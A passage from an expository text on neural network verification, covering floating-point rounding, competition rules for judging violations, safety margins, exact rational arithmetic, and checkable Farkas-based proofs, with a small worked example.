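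The verifier rounds while it computes regions and bounds, and the network rounds whenever it runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that the result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. In double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. So two machines that add a neuron's inputs in different orders can produce slightly different outputs from the same weights. Even a correct proof about the network in real-number arithmetic doesn't exactly describe what either machine computes.

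VNN-COMP had to deal with this when judging violations. Earlier competitions accepted a violation if it met the conditions within a small tolerance. Relaxing the conditions changes the problem, because a property that holds exactly may then fail, and two tools with opposite answers could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input a tool reports has to satisfy its conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses the unsafe set by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count as evidence against a tool that answered "safe". The organisers acknowledge that the standard program rounds too, so the rule makes results in borderline cases reproducible but doesn't settle whether the violation is real.

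A safety margin helps with both kinds of rounding. In the band example, y₂ is at most 1.25 when |y₁| ≤ 0.25, and the unsafe set begins at y₂ = 1.5, so rounding errors of 0.001 can't close the gap. An exact set shows how large the margin is. A complete verifier can provide similar assurance by proving the property for a slightly larger unsafe set, such as |y₁| ≤ 0.26 and y₂ ≥ 1.49. Kaulen and colleagues report that, according to PyRAT's developers, its bounds account for floating-point errors.

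A Lyapunov function is zero at the equilibrium, so near that point its value and its rate of decrease are both close to zero, which leaves a proof almost no margin. When Hyperlyve checks that the function decreases, it therefore excludes every state whose coordinates are all below 10⁻⁶ in absolute value. The excluded areas of two competing tools extend to about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². Hyperlyve's "sound and complete" theorem covers the ideal algorithm, which has no such exclusion and may never stop dividing regions.

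### Rational arithmetic and checkable proofs

A verifier can avoid its own rounding errors by computing with fractions. A stored network's weights are floating-point numbers, which are fractions, and an exact method only adds, multiplies, divides and compares them. If the input set can be described exactly in fractions, then so can every region and vertex of a ReLU network.

However, the numbers get long. A single-precision weight has 24 significant binary digits. Pulling back a neuron in the sixth layer multiplies six weights at a time, which can produce 144 digits before the program adds up the products, while double precision holds only 53. Cutting regions makes the fractions longer. Katz and colleagues estimate that precise arithmetic is at least ten times slower, which is plausible given these lengths, and exact methods are already slow. Fractions also don't address the rounding that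 happens when the network runs.

Another approach lets the verifier round numbers in its calculations but requires it to produce a proof that a simpler program can check. This proof checker can be much smaller than the verifier. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), a mature verifier is so large that proving it correct would be close to infeasible.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes such proofs for verifiers that split a problem and solve linear programs. The proof is a tree with the same splits as the verifier's search. At each leaf, the proof has to show that a list of linear conditions has no solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever such a list has no solution, multiplying the conditions by suitable numbers and adding them gives an obvious contradiction. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*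 (2023) explains that the proof only has to store those numbers, as a vector.

In the band example, the tree has one split, at x₁ = 0, and two leaves. An unsafe output in the right half would have to satisfy

- x₁ ≤ 0.25,
- h₃ ≤ 1,
- x₁ + h₃ ≥ 1.5.

Adding the first two conditions gives x₁ + h₃ ≤ 1.25, which contradicts the third. The proof for this leaf therefore consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and 1. The condition h₃ ≤ 1 needs its own short proof, because it follows from x₂ ≤ 1 only through the ReLU. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) calls such steps bound tightening lemmas and looks for ways to shorten the proofs that use them.

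The checker goes through the tree and computes sums of products without dividing, which keeps rounding errors smaller. If rounding has made the verifier wrongly answer "safe", the check fails at some leaf and the user gets a warning. A failed check doesn't always mean that the network is unsafe, since rounding can spoil the proof of a correct answer.

The checker must be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, so it makes errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. Researchers have since built a formally verified checker.

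Proofs can also get long, because their size depends mainly on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). Branch and bound can keep proofs shorter because it can close a leaf as soon as its bounds rule out unsafe outputs. A proof that a whole reachable set is complete would need a leaf for every region. On each path, it would also have to show that every neuron without a split can't take the other sign. For the 484,555 paths that nnenum followed for Property 2 on one ACAS Xu network, that could mean up to 145 million small proofs, though paths that begin with the same splits could share some of them.
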